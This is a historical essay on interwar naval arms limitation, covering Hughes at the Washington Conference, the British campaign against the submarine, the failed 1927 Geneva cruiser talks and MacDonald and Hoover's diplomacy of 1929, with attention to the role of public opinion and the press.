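The Americans were also reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. A codebreaking office in New York under Herbert Yardley, which the State and War departments secretly funded, decoded them, and Yardley published some in *The American Black Chamber* in 1931. In the most important one, dated 28 November 1921, the Japanese government told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and particularly with the United States. It instructed them to try for a ratio of 10:6.5 and, if they had to fall back to 10:6, to obtain a guarantee that the powers would at least leave Pacific defences as they were.

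This telegram helps show how real Kato's difficulties at home were. Four days before he told Hughes how hard it would be to accept 60 percent, his government had authorized him to accept it on a condition close to the one he asked for. Japan's win-set was therefore larger than he made it sound. Still, the demand about fortifications came from Tokyo and the naval opposition he described did exist, so he was not simply bluffing. The telegram does not show whether he could have given up the *Mutsu*.

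The decoded message gave Hughes a reason to hold out for 60 percent when a less well-informed negotiator might have settled for 65. It probably gave him confidence at an important moment, but he soon learned much the same from ordinary diplomacy. Kato raised the fortifications with Balfour on 1 December and with Hughes the next day. A few days later, Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that the foreign minister, Uchida Yasuya, was keeping to a policy of yielding on the ratio as part of a wider agreement about the Pacific. Codebreaking also cannot explain why the British accepted parity or why the American navy gave up its larger plan.

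### Shipyards and budgets

A simpler explanation of Hughes's success is that the United States could outbuild everyone. Its fifteen unfinished ships were a real and visible threat, but finishing them required money from Congress. Fanning writes that without a treaty, Hughes would have had to gamble on Congress supporting the building programme, and that he knew the public would not approve of large spending on arms. The campaign that made his offer popular therefore also weakened the threat behind it. Still, the British and Japanese governments could not be certain that Congress would refuse the money, and a mistake would have been very expensive for them.

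Japan and Britain had good reasons of their own to stop the naval race. Japan's naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. An American naval critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), estimated that Japan was spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, compared with less than a tenth in the United States. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty* puts Japan's capital ships at 55 percent of the American number when the talks began, and its economy at 18 percent of the American one. In an unlimited race, Japan could expect to fall well below 60 percent of American strength, whatever its admirals thought they needed for a war. In Britain, Lloyd George wanted money for welfare reforms.

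These pressures largely explain why both governments wanted a treaty, but not why it cut so deeply. The General Board's plan would also have saved Britain and Japan from an unlimited race, with the American limit about two-thirds higher. Without the speech, the three navies might have spent the winter arguing over how to measure their existing strength, as the Japanese delegation tried to do even after it. By naming the ships and the ratio in public, Hughes made his own figures the starting point, and he had the gallery's applause before any expert could object. The tactic therefore probably changed the outcome, mainly by lowering the ceiling and speeding up the agreement, and much less by persuading the other governments that they needed one.

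### The treaties and the Senate

The delegates signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922. It kept Hughes's ratio for capital ships and added France and Italy at about 1.67 each. It banned new capital ships for ten years, with agreed exceptions, and limited most aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons each. It also included the ban on new Pacific fortifications and the limits on cruisers' size and guns. The Four-Power Treaty, between the United States, Britain, Japan and France, replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance with a promise to confer about disputes in the Pacific. In the Nine-Power Treaty, all the governments attending the conference promised to respect China's territory and allow equal access to its trade.

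Harding then used Borah's resolution to press the senators who had voted for it, reminding them in his message presenting the treaties that the naval agreement was "in accordance with your expressed wish". A senator who now voted against it would have to explain why he had asked for a conference the year before. Wilson, by contrast, had brought home a treaty the Senate had not requested. Lodge and Underwood could also defend the treaties to their own parties.

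Borah called the treaties only a first step, and wanted the abolition of submarines and equal capital-ship fleets for France and Japan. Like other critics, he objected most to the Four-Power Treaty, which looked to them like an alliance. The Senate approved it on 24 March 1922 by 67 votes to 27, only four more than the necessary two-thirds, after adding a statement that it involved no alliance or commitment to use armed force. It would have failed without the votes of twelve Democrats. The popularity of naval cuts had won only limited support for an agreement about consultation in the Pacific, even though Japan's acceptance of the cuts depended on it.

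The naval treaty itself passed easily. According to the Congressional Record's *Naval Armament Treaty* (1922), the Senate took it up in open session on 29 March. The Senate approved it the same day by 74 votes to 1, with only Joseph France of Maryland against, and approved the Nine-Power Treaty by 66 to 0. The five governments did not deposit their ratifications in Washington until 17 August 1923, as Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) notes, and the naval treaty then came into force.

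## Britain's appeal against the submarine, 1921–1922

Hughes had used an American audience to help commit three governments to scrapping battleships. In December 1921 the British delegates appealed to the same audience to support abolishing the submarine, which Hughes had not proposed. Their plan was less direct than his, because American voters would have to persuade Hughes, who would then have to persuade France, Italy and Japan.

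### A weapon for weaker navies

German submarines had come close to forcing Britain out of the war by sinking the merchant ships that supplied it. The laws of war required a warship to stop and search a merchant vessel, and to see to the safety of its crew, before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this became an easy target, and German commanders often attacked without warning. Britain's humanitarian argument for banning submarines was strong, but a ban would also have served British interests by removing the worst threat to the country's trade while leaving its surface fleet intact.

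Many Americans felt the same horror. Carrie Chapman Catt, the founder of the League of Women Voters, called the submarine "Hell born; satanic, diabolic, infernal" and wanted to outlaw any nation that supported it. According to Raza, the British delegates knew that the other four naval powers would oppose a ban but thought that a humanitarian appeal might win over the American public.

*The French Navy and the Washington Conference* (White 1969) explains that the French navy came out of the war with obsolete ships, low morale and too little money because the army on the Western Front had taken most of the country's military resources. According to Joel Blatt's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, the French admirals' plan of September 1920, more than a year before the conference, gave the navy the task of defending France, North Africa and the waters between them, which colonial troops would have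 to cross in a war. The planners chiefly had Italy in mind as the enemy there. France already led Italy by 25 percent in battleships, so they put off building more and gave priority to lighter ships. Gustave de Kerguezec, an influential member of parliament's navy and finance committees, thought the battleship "absolutely out of date" and worked to add submarines to the navy's requests.

### Hughes writes to Briand

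The French had mostly waited for a month while others negotiated. On 15 December, Hughes offered them 175,000 tons of capital ships, the same as Italy and half the 350,000 tons they had asked for. Briand had gone home by then, and on 16 December Hughes wrote to him directly. He argued that France would gain from the treaty because, without it, the American and British navies would each soon have a million tons of capital ships, more than six times the French total. If France had made the same proportional cut as the other powers, it would have kept only 102,000 tons, and he was not asking for that. He also suggested that France should spend its money on reconstruction before battleships. Blatt reads this as a thinly disguised threat, since France owed the United States large war debts.

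Briand agreed to the ratio on 18 December, but only for capital ships, which he described as weapons of attack. He refused to extend it to lighter ships and submarines, and warned that parliament would turn his government out if he did. *The Naval Ratio*, a press report telegraphed from Washington the next day, explained that the French hoped to get the maximum allowance of submarines in return. Briand's government had already told its delegates on 17 December that they could give way on battleships if the conference accepted 330,000 tons of lighter ships and 90,000 tons of submarines for France.

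Hughes had quickly got what he needed for the capital-ship treaty. But Admiral Ferdinand de Bon, the chief French naval expert, resented an exchange that had bypassed the delegation, and Briand already had one unpopular concession to defend at home before the submarine talks had properly begun.

### The appeal of 22 December

The British wanted to present their case in a full public session, as Hughes had done in November, but Hughes prevented it. Birn (1970), in *Open Diplomacy at the Washington Conference of 1921–2*, cites a letter to Lloyd George from Maurice Hankey, who was with the British delegation. Hankey wrote that Hughes did so because an open session might call the "moral position of the United States" into question. Raza, too, thinks Hughes feared the consequences at home.

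Balfour and Lord Lee, the head of the Admiralty, spoke in committee, beginning on 22 December. They had no gallery of congressmen to cheer them, and newspapers working from the transcripts chose what to report. Balfour described the horrors of the German submarine campaign in graphic terms, but the *Chicago Tribune* reported mainly his technical arguments. The French, Italian and Japanese delegates immediately objected to a ban.

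Hughes at first avoided stating the American position. He then read out the report of the Advisory Committee, a citizens' panel that had unanimously recommended keeping submarines, within the ratio he had already proposed. This allowed him to turn down the British request in the name of the American public.

The report was poor evidence of what that public thought. The committee had adopted it on 1 December, and its bulletins, which Raza examined, show that it had not yet received any letters about submarines. By 15 December it had 37,376 letters calling for the submarine to be abolished or for total disarmament. The National Council for the Limitation of Armaments had urged people to write, and in the next thirteen days another 365,203 such letters arrived, while 23,305 favoured some other policy on submarines. About half a million more letters in those thirteen days asked the committee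 to leave matters to the delegates' judgment. The totals show strong, organized support for a ban, but they cannot show what most Americans wanted, because the clerks counted a letter twice if it made two requests and campaigns had prompted much of the mail. The committee did not change its report.

Constance Drexel, a reporter for the Philadelphia *Public Ledger*, revealed on 24 December that the committee had voted before collecting any opinions. Raza found no other newspaper that took up the story. Drexel also criticized the committee's four women for approving the report. Two of them, Anna Bird and Alice Ames Winter, had met representatives of women's organizations on 12 December. Drexel wrote that nearly everyone there had asked them to reconsider, but another reporter at the meeting heard only some of the women argue for abolition.

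The British appeal did bring some movement. According to a minister's answer from February 1922, in UK Parliament's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*, the Americans had first proposed 90,000 tons of submarines each for Britain and the United States, 54,000 for Japan, and 31,500 each for France and Italy. After the British plea they lowered the British and American figure to 60,000, and the other three navies would have kept what they had. France was asking for 90,000 tons, one and a half times the new British figure and nearly three times its own allowance under the first proposal.

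### How American newspapers divided

Nearly all of the newspapers had praised Hughes in November, but they disagreed about Balfour and Lee's proposal to abolish submarines. The *New York Herald* and *The Independent* supported it. The *Washington Post* opposed it, arguing that it would strengthen the British navy at everyone else's expense. William Randolph Hearst's *New York American* demanded a large American submarine fleet and portrayed Britain as the likely invader. One of its contributors, Henry Woodhouse, claimed that the British wanted a ban so that they could convert their submarines to mining the seabed.

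The *Chicago Tribune* represented a more moderate group of papers, which treated abolition as a noble idea with no chance of success and advised readers to trust the government's experts. Several front pages carried almost the same headline about four powers opposing Britain. The headline was accurate, but it made the American government look like part of a majority that would not move, although its position was the only one American readers might have changed. Raza found that reporters who speculated freely about French and British motives hardly asked why Hughes had closed the debate or refused a ban.

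The press was much more united on France. When the talks on submarine tonnage broke down, the *Herald*'s Louis Seibold wrote that the French government had "torpedoed the American plan". *The Independent* said the French suffered from "neurotic cynicism" brought on by the war. A few writers, mostly at the *New York Times*, gave the more ordinary explanation that Briand led a weak government and faced a nationalist parliament. The *Times* also admitted on 30 December that the American press had been too quick to blame France for every setback.

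Before the conference opened, Tarbell had feared that when things went badly, the delegates and the press would make one nation a scapegoat and try to overwhelm it instead of persuading it. "You work nothing out with scapegoats," she wrote.

### The decision in Paris

On 26 December the French government's defence council met to settle its position. The naval staff argued that 330,000 and 90,000 tons were enough to protect the route to North Africa and more than Italy could afford to match. Paul Doumer, the finance minister, asked whether the navy really meant to build so much. Gabriel Guist'hau, the navy minister, called the tonnage indispensable but said he would not "spend one centime" on the battleships that France had just won the right to keep building. Briand regretted that no one had told him this earlier, when he could have traded battleships for lighter vessels.

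Briand also feared that if the Washington conference broke down, Britain and the United States would press France over its war debts. Even so, the next day his government ordered the delegation not to reduce either tonnage figure. Sarraut, the minister of colonies and now head of the delegation, announced the decision in Washington on 28 December.

Hughes replied that he was disappointed. He said that if submarines were meant to defend fleets, their numbers should be related to the size of those fleets. He added that Britain and the United States would have to build many more submarines to stay in proportion, which could hardly count as limitation. Balfour was harsher. He treated such a large French force as a threat to British commerce and said Britain would build whatever smaller ships it thought necessary to counter that threat.

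Two days later Lee read aloud from articles that Commander Raoul Castex had published in the French navy's *Revue Maritime* in 1920, as evidence that French officers approved of the German submarine campaign and might copy it against Britain. Madsen (2023), in *The Battle of Jutland and the teaching of naval warfare*, counts Castex among the French navy's leading original thinkers between the wars and describes his lectures to army officers on how a weaker naval power might fight. The French delegates disowned his views, and French critics complained that Lee had presented Castex's summary of German reasoning as Castex's own opinion. The argument came up again at the end of January. Lee had read a French officer's words to the world's press and turned a dispute about numbers into an accusation about French intentions, which made it harder for Sarraut to compromise without seeming to admit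 the charge.

Sarraut also protested against the American newspaper campaign. Birn, who compares the British and French experience at Washington, argues that supporters of open diplomacy had hoped for simplicity but got "a host of new complexities". The American papers blamed France even though it had an official information and press service, so having a press office was evidently not enough. Robert Vansittart, who helped the British foreign secretary with the newspapers, by contrast remembered receiving journalists single-handed because there was no press department.

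The British embassy in Paris reported in February that many French newspapers blamed France's delegates for tactical errors. Nationalists were angrier about the limit on battleships and equality with Italy than about the refusal to limit submarines. Briand's government fell in January, partly because of the Washington conference, and his successor, Raymond Poincaré, joked that Briand had opened his suitcase and loyally shown that it was empty. In *Open Diplomacy*, a reply to Birn, Campbell (1972) suggests that Briand might have done better to walk out dramatically, and that France would have been no worse off.

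### Rules without a limit

The conference could still agree on how navies should use submarines. Elihu Root proposed rules applying the ordinary law of war to submarines. A submarine could not attack a merchant ship unless the ship refused to stop for a search, and could not sink it before the crew and passengers were safe. An officer who broke the rules could be punished as if for piracy, even if he was under orders. The five governments signed the rules as a separate treaty on 6 February 1922, but the French government never put it to parliament, and it never came into force.

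The lack of a limit on submarine numbers did more harm. With French submarine building unrestricted, the British refused the limit on cruiser and destroyer tonnage that Hughes had proposed in November. These ships did hunt submarines, but the refusal also suited the Admiralty, which wanted many of them anyway. France then built the light fleet that its naval staff had planned before the conference, and in 1930 it again stayed outside limits on these classes.

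### Why the appeal failed

The British appeal is unlikely to have created the French demand, because Paris had asked for 90,000 tons of submarines five days before Balfour and Lee spoke, and the French navy's preference for lighter ships went back to 1920. Public pressure probably hardened the French position a little. French officials considered lowering the figure for lighter ships to 320,000 tons, but Briand rejected this, apparently because he thought so small a concession would anger his parliament without satisfying the Americans. But the French president, the Chamber's navy committee and a maritime pressure group were already uneasy before the worst of the American coverage.

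Divided American opinion better explains why there was no ban. It let Hughes refuse one with little political risk, and without his support the British stood alone. But he kept the debate out of open session and relied on a report written before the letters, so he was not simply following the public. Even a united American public would have had to persuade three other governments.

The failure to limit submarine numbers came mainly from France's interest in the Mediterranean, which American press coverage could not change. Doumer's question suggests that this interest did not strictly require 90,000 tons, and a different offer might have lowered the figure. In 1919 Britain and the United States had promised to defend France against Germany, but they then let the promise lapse. Lloyd George discussed a new guarantee with Briand in London in December 1921 and at Cannes in January 1922, but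 offered relatively little. Blatt thinks that a joint British and American guarantee with no time limit, in exchange for limits on submarines and light ships, would have given the French a difficult choice. Hughes had backed his public appeal in November by offering to scrap American ships, but Balfour and Lee made France no comparable offer.

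## The failed Geneva naval conference, 1927

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the competition moved from battleships to cruisers. Congress authorized eight large cruisers in 1924, but the American navy did not begin the first until October 1926. By November 1927 the Royal Navy had eleven 10,000-ton cruisers under construction, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1927).

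### Coolidge's invitation

President Calvin Coolidge wanted to cut federal spending, and more cruisers would be expensive. Time (1927) joked that only economy, prosperity, morality and Divine Providence ranked above naval disarmament among his favourite subjects for speeches. A treaty would let him claim credit for both peace and thrift, and would answer the many congressmen who wanted more ships. In January 1927 the House rejected money for three more cruisers by only two votes, the Senate then approved it by two to one, and Coolidge reluctantly signed the bill. Fanning thinks Coolidge had agreed to support a separate bill for ten cruisers mainly so that the threat of building them would bring other governments to a conference.

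On 10 February Coolidge asked Britain, Japan, France and Italy to negotiate limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines at Geneva, where the League of Nations' Preparatory Commission was already discussing disarmament in general. Coolidge (1927) explained in *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations* that the commission was close to deadlock because some governments refused to limit navies separately from armies and air forces. He was willing to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to the smaller ships but hesitated to offer "rigid proposals". The next day he told reporters that for navies "we have a formula" (Coolidge Foundation, *Press Conference, February 11, 1927*). That was true of the ratio, but nobody had agreed on the tonnage it would apply to.

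France and Italy refused to take part. On 1 March, in *Excerpts of the President's News Conference* (1927), Coolidge said he doubted that the remaining three governments could reach an agreement. His secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, had gone on a two-week holiday without arranging for anyone to deal with them. From March to June the three governments corresponded only about who would attend. Charles Evans Hughes and Kellogg both declined to lead the American delegation, so the job went to Hugh Gibson, a capable career diplomat who ranked below the main British and Japanese delegates.

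The Americans thought they had already settled the hardest question, equality with Britain. In the autumn of 1926 Admiral Hilary Jones had visited Admiral Sir David Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, who agreed "unequivocally" to equality in every class of ship. But Lord Robert Cecil, the British delegate to the Preparatory Commission, had told Gibson that Britain cared less about the relative number of cruisers than the absolute number. No one established whether Beatty meant equality at 300,000 tons or at 600,000 tons, which were very different proposals.

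### Seventy cruisers or 400,000 tons

The conference opened on 20 June. Its main dispute concerned heavy cruisers, which carried eight-inch guns, and light cruisers, which carried six-inch guns.

| | American position | British position |
|---|---|---|
| Total for each of the two navies | 250,000 to 300,000 tons at first; 400,000 at most | 70 British cruisers, about 608,000 tons |
| Heavy cruisers | 25 | 15 at first; later 12 |
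| Other new cruisers | Free to carry eight-inch guns | At most 7,500 tons, with six-inch guns |

Admiral Lord Jellicoe explained the figure of seventy cruisers at a public session in July. He said a fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, so Britain's fifteen capital ships required twenty-five. The other forty-five would protect trade, but about twelve of them would be refitting or refuelling at any time. The remaining thirty-three had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or roughly 2,500 miles each. He admitted that raiders would still get through. Fanning thinks that by this reasoning no affordable number of cruisers would be enough.

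A total of 400,000 tons would have ruled out the British plan. Britain's fifteen heavy cruisers would have used 150,000 tons, leaving enough for thirty-three light cruisers of 7,500 tons each, or forty-eight cruisers in all. With the same tonnage, the United States could have built its twenty-five heavy cruisers and twenty light ones, giving it ten more of the stronger ships than Britain. The Conservative politician Duff Cooper had made this point, and The Spectator called it one of "transcendent importance", although its editors still thought the Cabinet was wrong to let the conference fail over it.

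The dispute over guns arose from geography. The American navy had few bases in the Pacific, so it wanted large ships that could carry fuel for long voyages. Large ships could also carry eight-inch guns, which fired 250-pound shells, while six-inch guns fired 100-pound shells. The smaller gun fired faster because sailors could load it by hand. Britain had bases around the world and dozens of merchant ships that could mount six-inch guns in wartime, but not eight-inch ones. Those armed merchant ships would be much more useful if all new cruisers carried six-inch guns. Each side wanted a rule that suited its own navy, and each had a reasonable strategic case.

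The Japanese wanted lower totals than the British did and a better ratio than 5:5:3, but mostly waited to see what the others would offer. According to Time, Gibson told reporters that the Americans could be happy with either Britain or Japan "were t'other dear charmer away".

### Admirals and newspapers

All three delegations had kept their proposals secret. Beatty thought that the United States had "scored tremendously at Washington by withholding her proposals" and wanted Britain to get any available credit this time. Cecil soon concluded that the Admiralty's secrecy had been a mistake, because the Americans had arrived suspicious and with no guidance about what the British wanted. Some officials in Washington at first expected to accept the British plan for cruisers, according to the Star (Christchurch)'s *U.S. and Britain on Agreement on Naval Cuts* (1927), but they had not yet seen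 the total tonnage.

For the next two weeks naval officers ran the talks, in technical committees and informal meetings. In early July the State Department told its delegates to insist on a maximum of 400,000 tons. Rear Admiral Frank Schofield, who was tired of compromising with the British, wrote the proposal over the Fourth of July weekend. Jones presented it to the technical committee on 5 July. At a stormy meeting of British and American delegates the next day, Cecil angrily asked whether the proposal was an ultimatum. Schofield later told another delegate that he would rather break up the conference than sacrifice national interests.

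French journalists had meanwhile revealed the large British tonnage figure, and American newspapers attacked it. The shipbuilders' lobbyist William Shearer supplied reporters with anti-British material, though Fanning finds that he made little difference. The British Cabinet told its delegates to explain Britain's aims through their press contacts, and the delegates asked for a public session on 11 July. Gibson and the Japanese delegate Ishii Kikujiro objected that public scrutiny would harden everyone's views, but they won only a short delay. On 14 July each delegation restated its position "with polemic fervor", according to *Time*.

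Publicity also constrained the British government in a way that some ministers had not intended. They worried that publicly demanding seventy cruisers might commit them to a building programme the Cabinet had not approved.

Private talks went better than the public session. Within three days of it, British and Japanese delegates had agreed on a compromise that allowed Britain and the United States 500,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan 325,000. Britain and the United States could each have twelve heavy cruisers and Japan eight, while light cruisers could carry only six-inch guns. Cecil thought an agreement was near. But Schofield rewrote Gibson's cable to Washington, removing the arguments for concessions, and the American government rejected the plan. *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Gibson) to the Secretary of State* reports that on 19 July the British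 Cabinet called Cecil and the navy minister, William Bridgeman, home for consultations. The Cabinet then insisted on the six-inch gun. Publicity had made a compromise harder, but officers and ministers defeated this one in private.

During the break both governments took their arguments to the public again. On 27 July ministers told the House of Lords that a temporary arrangement should be easy, but that Britain could not let it look like an "immutable principle" (Hansard, 1927). The next day Kellogg ridiculed the British claim that small cruisers were only defensive, pointing out that a small German cruiser, the *Emden*, had been the most effective raider of the war (Evening Post, 1927). Coolidge had already telegraphed from his holiday in South Dakota, "Let blame fall where may." He later wrote that the United States could be content to have made a fair offer and left others responsible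 for rejecting it. The conference ended without a treaty on 4 August.

### The Cabinet and Cecil's resignation

British ministers knew that disarmament was popular. In April 1927 Lord Salisbury, a senior minister and Cecil's brother, told the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs discussed strategy, that the public was looking forward to some relief from military spending. He said that Britain had very good reasons to refuse one principle then under discussion, but that refusing "might be impolitic" because of public opinion, particularly in England. *Britain's Policy-Making Elite, the Naval Disarmament Puzzle, and Public Opinion, 1927–1932* (1994) quotes both remarks from the minutes. Salisbury thought public opinion affected how Britain should present a refusal, and perhaps whether it could refuse at all.

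Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, was more willing to let the talks fail. He thought that without a treaty the Americans would probably build only ten cruisers, and that a collapse might even produce a reaction in the United States in favour of limits. He also complained that Britain always had to humour American vanity. Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, feared that failure would end any prospect of wider disarmament, but the Cabinet sided with Churchill and Beatty.

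Cecil wrote to the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, on 9 August that he could not stay in office. Baldwin was in Canada and did not receive the letter until later that month, and the resignation became public at the end of August, according to *Out of Cabinet*, a press report of the time. The government worried about bad publicity at home and especially in the United States, and Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office's American department wrote a memorandum about the likely effect on American opinion. The worry made sense, since American newspapers had blamed Britain all summer and Cecil, one of Britain's negotiators, now partly agreed with them.

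In November Cecil explained his resignation to the House of Lords. The *Otago Daily Times*'s *Question of Disarmament* (1927) reports that he accused ministers led by Churchill of preferring failure to an agreement they considered dangerous. He said they had refused a compromise on seven-inch guns, and then an American suggestion that would in effect have postponed the gun question to a later conference. Cecil did not defend the American insistence on eight-inch guns. Lord Balfour, who had led the British delegation at Washington, replied that he still could not understand the resignation, and blamed the Americans for ignoring the Empire's dependence on seaborne food and trade.

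On the day Cecil spoke, Bridgeman told the Commons that, in light of the Geneva conference, the government would not begin two of the three cruisers planned for that year (Hansard, 1927). In July the government had refused to promise the Americans a smaller programme, but four months later it made a small cut on its own.

### Beatty's secret aims

Lisio (2014), in *War at the Peace Table*, argues that Beatty planned the conference to keep Britain's naval lead. In this account, the Admiralty had secretly discovered weaknesses in its new cruisers and wanted to reduce their effect through a treaty eliminating the eight-inch gun from all future cruisers. Beatty used Jones to draw Coolidge into a conference with a promise of equality that he never meant to keep, and he also misled Baldwin and the Cabinet. Churchill worked out some of this during the talks. He had already lost one fight with the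 Admiralty over cruisers, so he publicly supported its demand for superiority, knowing it would probably wreck the conference.

Lisio bases this account on Admiralty technical reports and private letters, and it explains why the British cared so much about a two-inch difference in guns. Fanning is less sure about Beatty's motives and suggests that Beatty may have wanted to sound Jones out on other matters. Although Beatty may have hidden the reason for his policy on guns, he gave the Cabinet some warning of the dispute over parity. On 20 May, a month before the conference, he told ministers that Britain needed seventy cruisers and that the Admiralty would not give way if the others insisted on equality at that number.

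The two historians also differ about Coolidge. In Fanning's account, he wanted disarmament only if it came easily. Lisio found a confidential American offer to compare navies by fighting power instead of tonnage, which would have let Britain have more small cruisers. Beatty rejected it, but the Americans did not realize this until well into the talks. Fanning's own evidence partly supports Lisio's view of Coolidge. In early June, Coolidge told his delegates that he might accept a formula allowing Britain to build more of the smaller ships. By late July, however, he was telling Kellogg not to depart from the American plan.

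### Votes for new ships

The Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Armaments* (1927) reported in February that if France alone caused the talks to fail, Congress would almost certainly press Coolidge to drop his opposition to new cruisers. During the talks, Kellogg warned Gibson that the British demands might increase congressional enthusiasm for naval building.

After Geneva, Coolidge backed a navy bill for seventy-one ships, including twenty-five heavy cruisers, costing $725 million. Peace groups flooded Congress with letters and telegrams, and after eight weeks the chairman of the House Naval Affairs Committee withdrew the bill. The navy then asked for fifteen heavy cruisers and one aircraft carrier. In the House debate, Charles Abernathy of North Carolina said he would have voted against new ships before the conference failed. Allen Treadway of Massachusetts said the failure put "an entirely different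 aspect" on the question, because the United States now had to keep up with other countries. The House passed the smaller bill, which became law in 1929.

The failure at Geneva weakened the best argument against building cruisers, which was that a treaty would soon make them unnecessary. Abernathy described a change of mind, but some politicians may have used the failure to justify a vote they already wanted to cast, since nearly half the House had supported more cruisers before the conference. Churchill's hope of a reaction in favour of limits was partly fulfilled, as the peace groups helped to shrink the programme by more than three-quarters, though they could not stop it.

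An essay in the American quarterly VQR, written as Coolidge's presidency was ending, offers another explanation. It argues that years of naval economies had made the public more suspicious of what Coolidge might concede than of what the British might ask. If so, his reputation for thrift, which made a conference attractive to him, also left him less room to compromise.

### Could public opinion have closed the gap?

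At Washington, Hughes had set aside much of the General Board's advice. In 1927 Kellogg suggested to the Board that Britain might have extra cruisers and destroyers if France and Italy built more submarines. The Board ignored the idea, and Kellogg later admitted to Coolidge that he did not understand all the technicalities and had to rely on the navy's opinion. Baldwin was equally distant from the talks and did not think their failure would hurt his government.

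Hughes had kept his proposal secret and surprised his audience by offering to scrap American ships. Gibson's proposal was also secret, but the United States had hardly any new cruisers to give up, and Kellogg recognized that it had nothing to offer. The Americans were asking Britain to limit real ships in return for limits on ships that Congress might never fund. Britain could have made a similarly dramatic offer, but Beatty would give "nothing without a quid pro quo".

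Even a better speech would probably not have settled the dispute over six-inch and eight-inch guns. Few voters had strong views on it, and if Lisio is right, the Admiralty could not publicly explain its real objection without revealing the weakness of its ships. Public pressure might have lowered the total tonnage, since taxpayers in both countries wanted savings, but only if Baldwin or Coolidge had used it against his own admirals.

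A short-term agreement had better prospects. At a private meeting in July, Cecil suggested limiting cruisers to the American figure of 400,000 tons until 1931 and postponing a decision on longer-term limits. The British government objected to anything that looked like a permanent surrender of its claims, while the Americans wanted Britain to recognize parity as a right. Both governments were partly concerned with how an agreement would look, and three weeks of public argument made it harder for either to accept a vague one.

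## MacDonald and Hoover appeal to opinion, 1929

At Geneva in 1927, the delegates argued over cruisers in public before they had agreed on anything. Herbert Hoover, who had been Coolidge's commerce secretary, became president in March 1929. Ramsay MacDonald became prime minister in June, leading a Labour government that had no majority in the Commons and had promised voters both disarmament and better relations with the United States. The two leaders took up the cruiser dispute privately, bargaining by letter and telegram through the summer. They turned to the public in earnest only in the autumn, when they were a few ships apart.

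### What MacDonald inherited

Anglo-American relations had grown worse after Geneva. In the summer of 1928, the British and French governments agreed to support limits on heavy cruisers but not on those with six-inch guns. The news leaked in Paris, and many Americans thought the British were trying to get by stealth what they had failed to get in 1927. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) quotes a *Manchester Guardian* editorial writer who thought in November 1928 that Britain and the United States had not been on such bad terms for many years.

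Historians have often credited MacDonald with ending the quarrel. McKercher (1992), in *From Enmity to Cooperation*, accepts that MacDonald played a crucial part but argues that Stanley Baldwin's Conservative government had begun repairing relations in its last seven months. In the summer of 1928 Baldwin told the British ambassador in Washington, Sir Esme Howard, that he wished to visit the United States after the next general election, and by February 1929 diplomats were privately discussing the trip. In January Baldwin's foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, had hinted in a speech that Britain might accept naval equality with the United States, and he soon added that Britain would not build against the American navy.

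Hoover was also making approaches. Before his inauguration he talked to Edward Price Bell, a Chicago newspaperman who had spent many years in London, about going there as an unofficial envoy whom the president could easily disown. Bell arrived in April and persuaded the *Observer* to campaign for reconciliation. On 22 April Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate at Geneva in 1927, proposed a "yardstick", a formula for comparing ships by age and guns as well as by tonnage. Two days later Baldwin told Frank Kellogg, the former secretary of state, that such a formula could produce an agreement. He was also delighted by the idea of meeting Hoover in Washington.

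McKercher is convincing about the tone of relations and about the visit, which was already half planned when MacDonald took it over from Baldwin. McKercher's argument about cruisers is weaker. Fanning records that as late as February 1929 Chamberlain admitted to Howard that he had had no policy towards the United States since Geneva. The Admiralty still wanted seventy cruisers when Baldwin left office.

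### Dawes's warning

The new American ambassador, Charles Dawes, who had just served four years as vice president, landed in England on 14 June. On 16 June he met MacDonald in Scotland, where they went through the speech Dawes was about to give in London and agreed to leave the rights of neutral ships in wartime until later. MacDonald hinted that his Admiralty would be more cooperative than in the past.

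MacDonald also asked Dawes about visiting the United States. Dawes reported in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State* that he had discouraged the idea. He had told MacDonald that some senators resented any presidential initiative in foreign affairs and would use a visit during the negotiations to confuse the public about the merits of an agreement. When a treaty came up for ratification, they would say that the prime minister had gone home with the United States "sewed up in his pocket". MacDonald's critics in Britain would say that Hoover had talked him into surrendering British sovereignty. MacDonald answered that he would not go until after ratification.

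He kept to this for four days. On 18 June Dawes told the Pilgrims, an Anglo-American society in London, that a commission of naval experts would probably fail and that statesmen would have to make the decisions. MacDonald spoke about disarmament in Scotland the same evening. Newspapers in both countries praised the speeches, but some reporters noticed that neither man had mentioned an invitation. To stop rumours that the trip had been cancelled, MacDonald had his private secretary, Robert Vansittart, announce on 20 June that he would go "at the first opportunity".

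Hall finds it remarkable how far MacDonald responded to British opinion and to Bell, against the diplomats' advice, in deciding whether to visit Washington. MacDonald seems to have followed opinion on this question, but Hoover had some part in shaping that opinion. In early June Bell had shown letters from the president to one of MacDonald's friends, Lord Thomson, and a few days later the editor of the *Observer* announced that MacDonald would be glad to visit Washington. Hoover had never told Dawes, however, what he thought of a visit.

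### The yardstick and the suspended cruisers

Gibson's yardstick, widely praised in April, did not exist, although he had told Robert Craigie of the Foreign Office that it was "ready in the President's safe". The navy secretary did not ask the General Board for one until 31 May, and the Board replied that nobody was likely to find a formula for fighting value. In July Hoover's secretary of state, Henry Stimson, tried to devise his own. In Hall's example, an 8,100-ton cruiser would have counted as 9,000 tons of smaller cruisers or 10,000 tons of destroyers. The Board rejected that too, partly because it did not want to recognize a class of small cruisers that it might then have to build.

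Gibson had already suggested a way round the difficulty on 27 June, when he told Craigie that each government could state the smallest cruiser fleet it would accept, and that the yardstick "could be made to fit in with the result". Hall calls it a mere public relations exercise, a justification for a settlement rather than a basis for one. That fairly describes its public use, but Hoover later found the idea useful for putting pressure on his own admirals.

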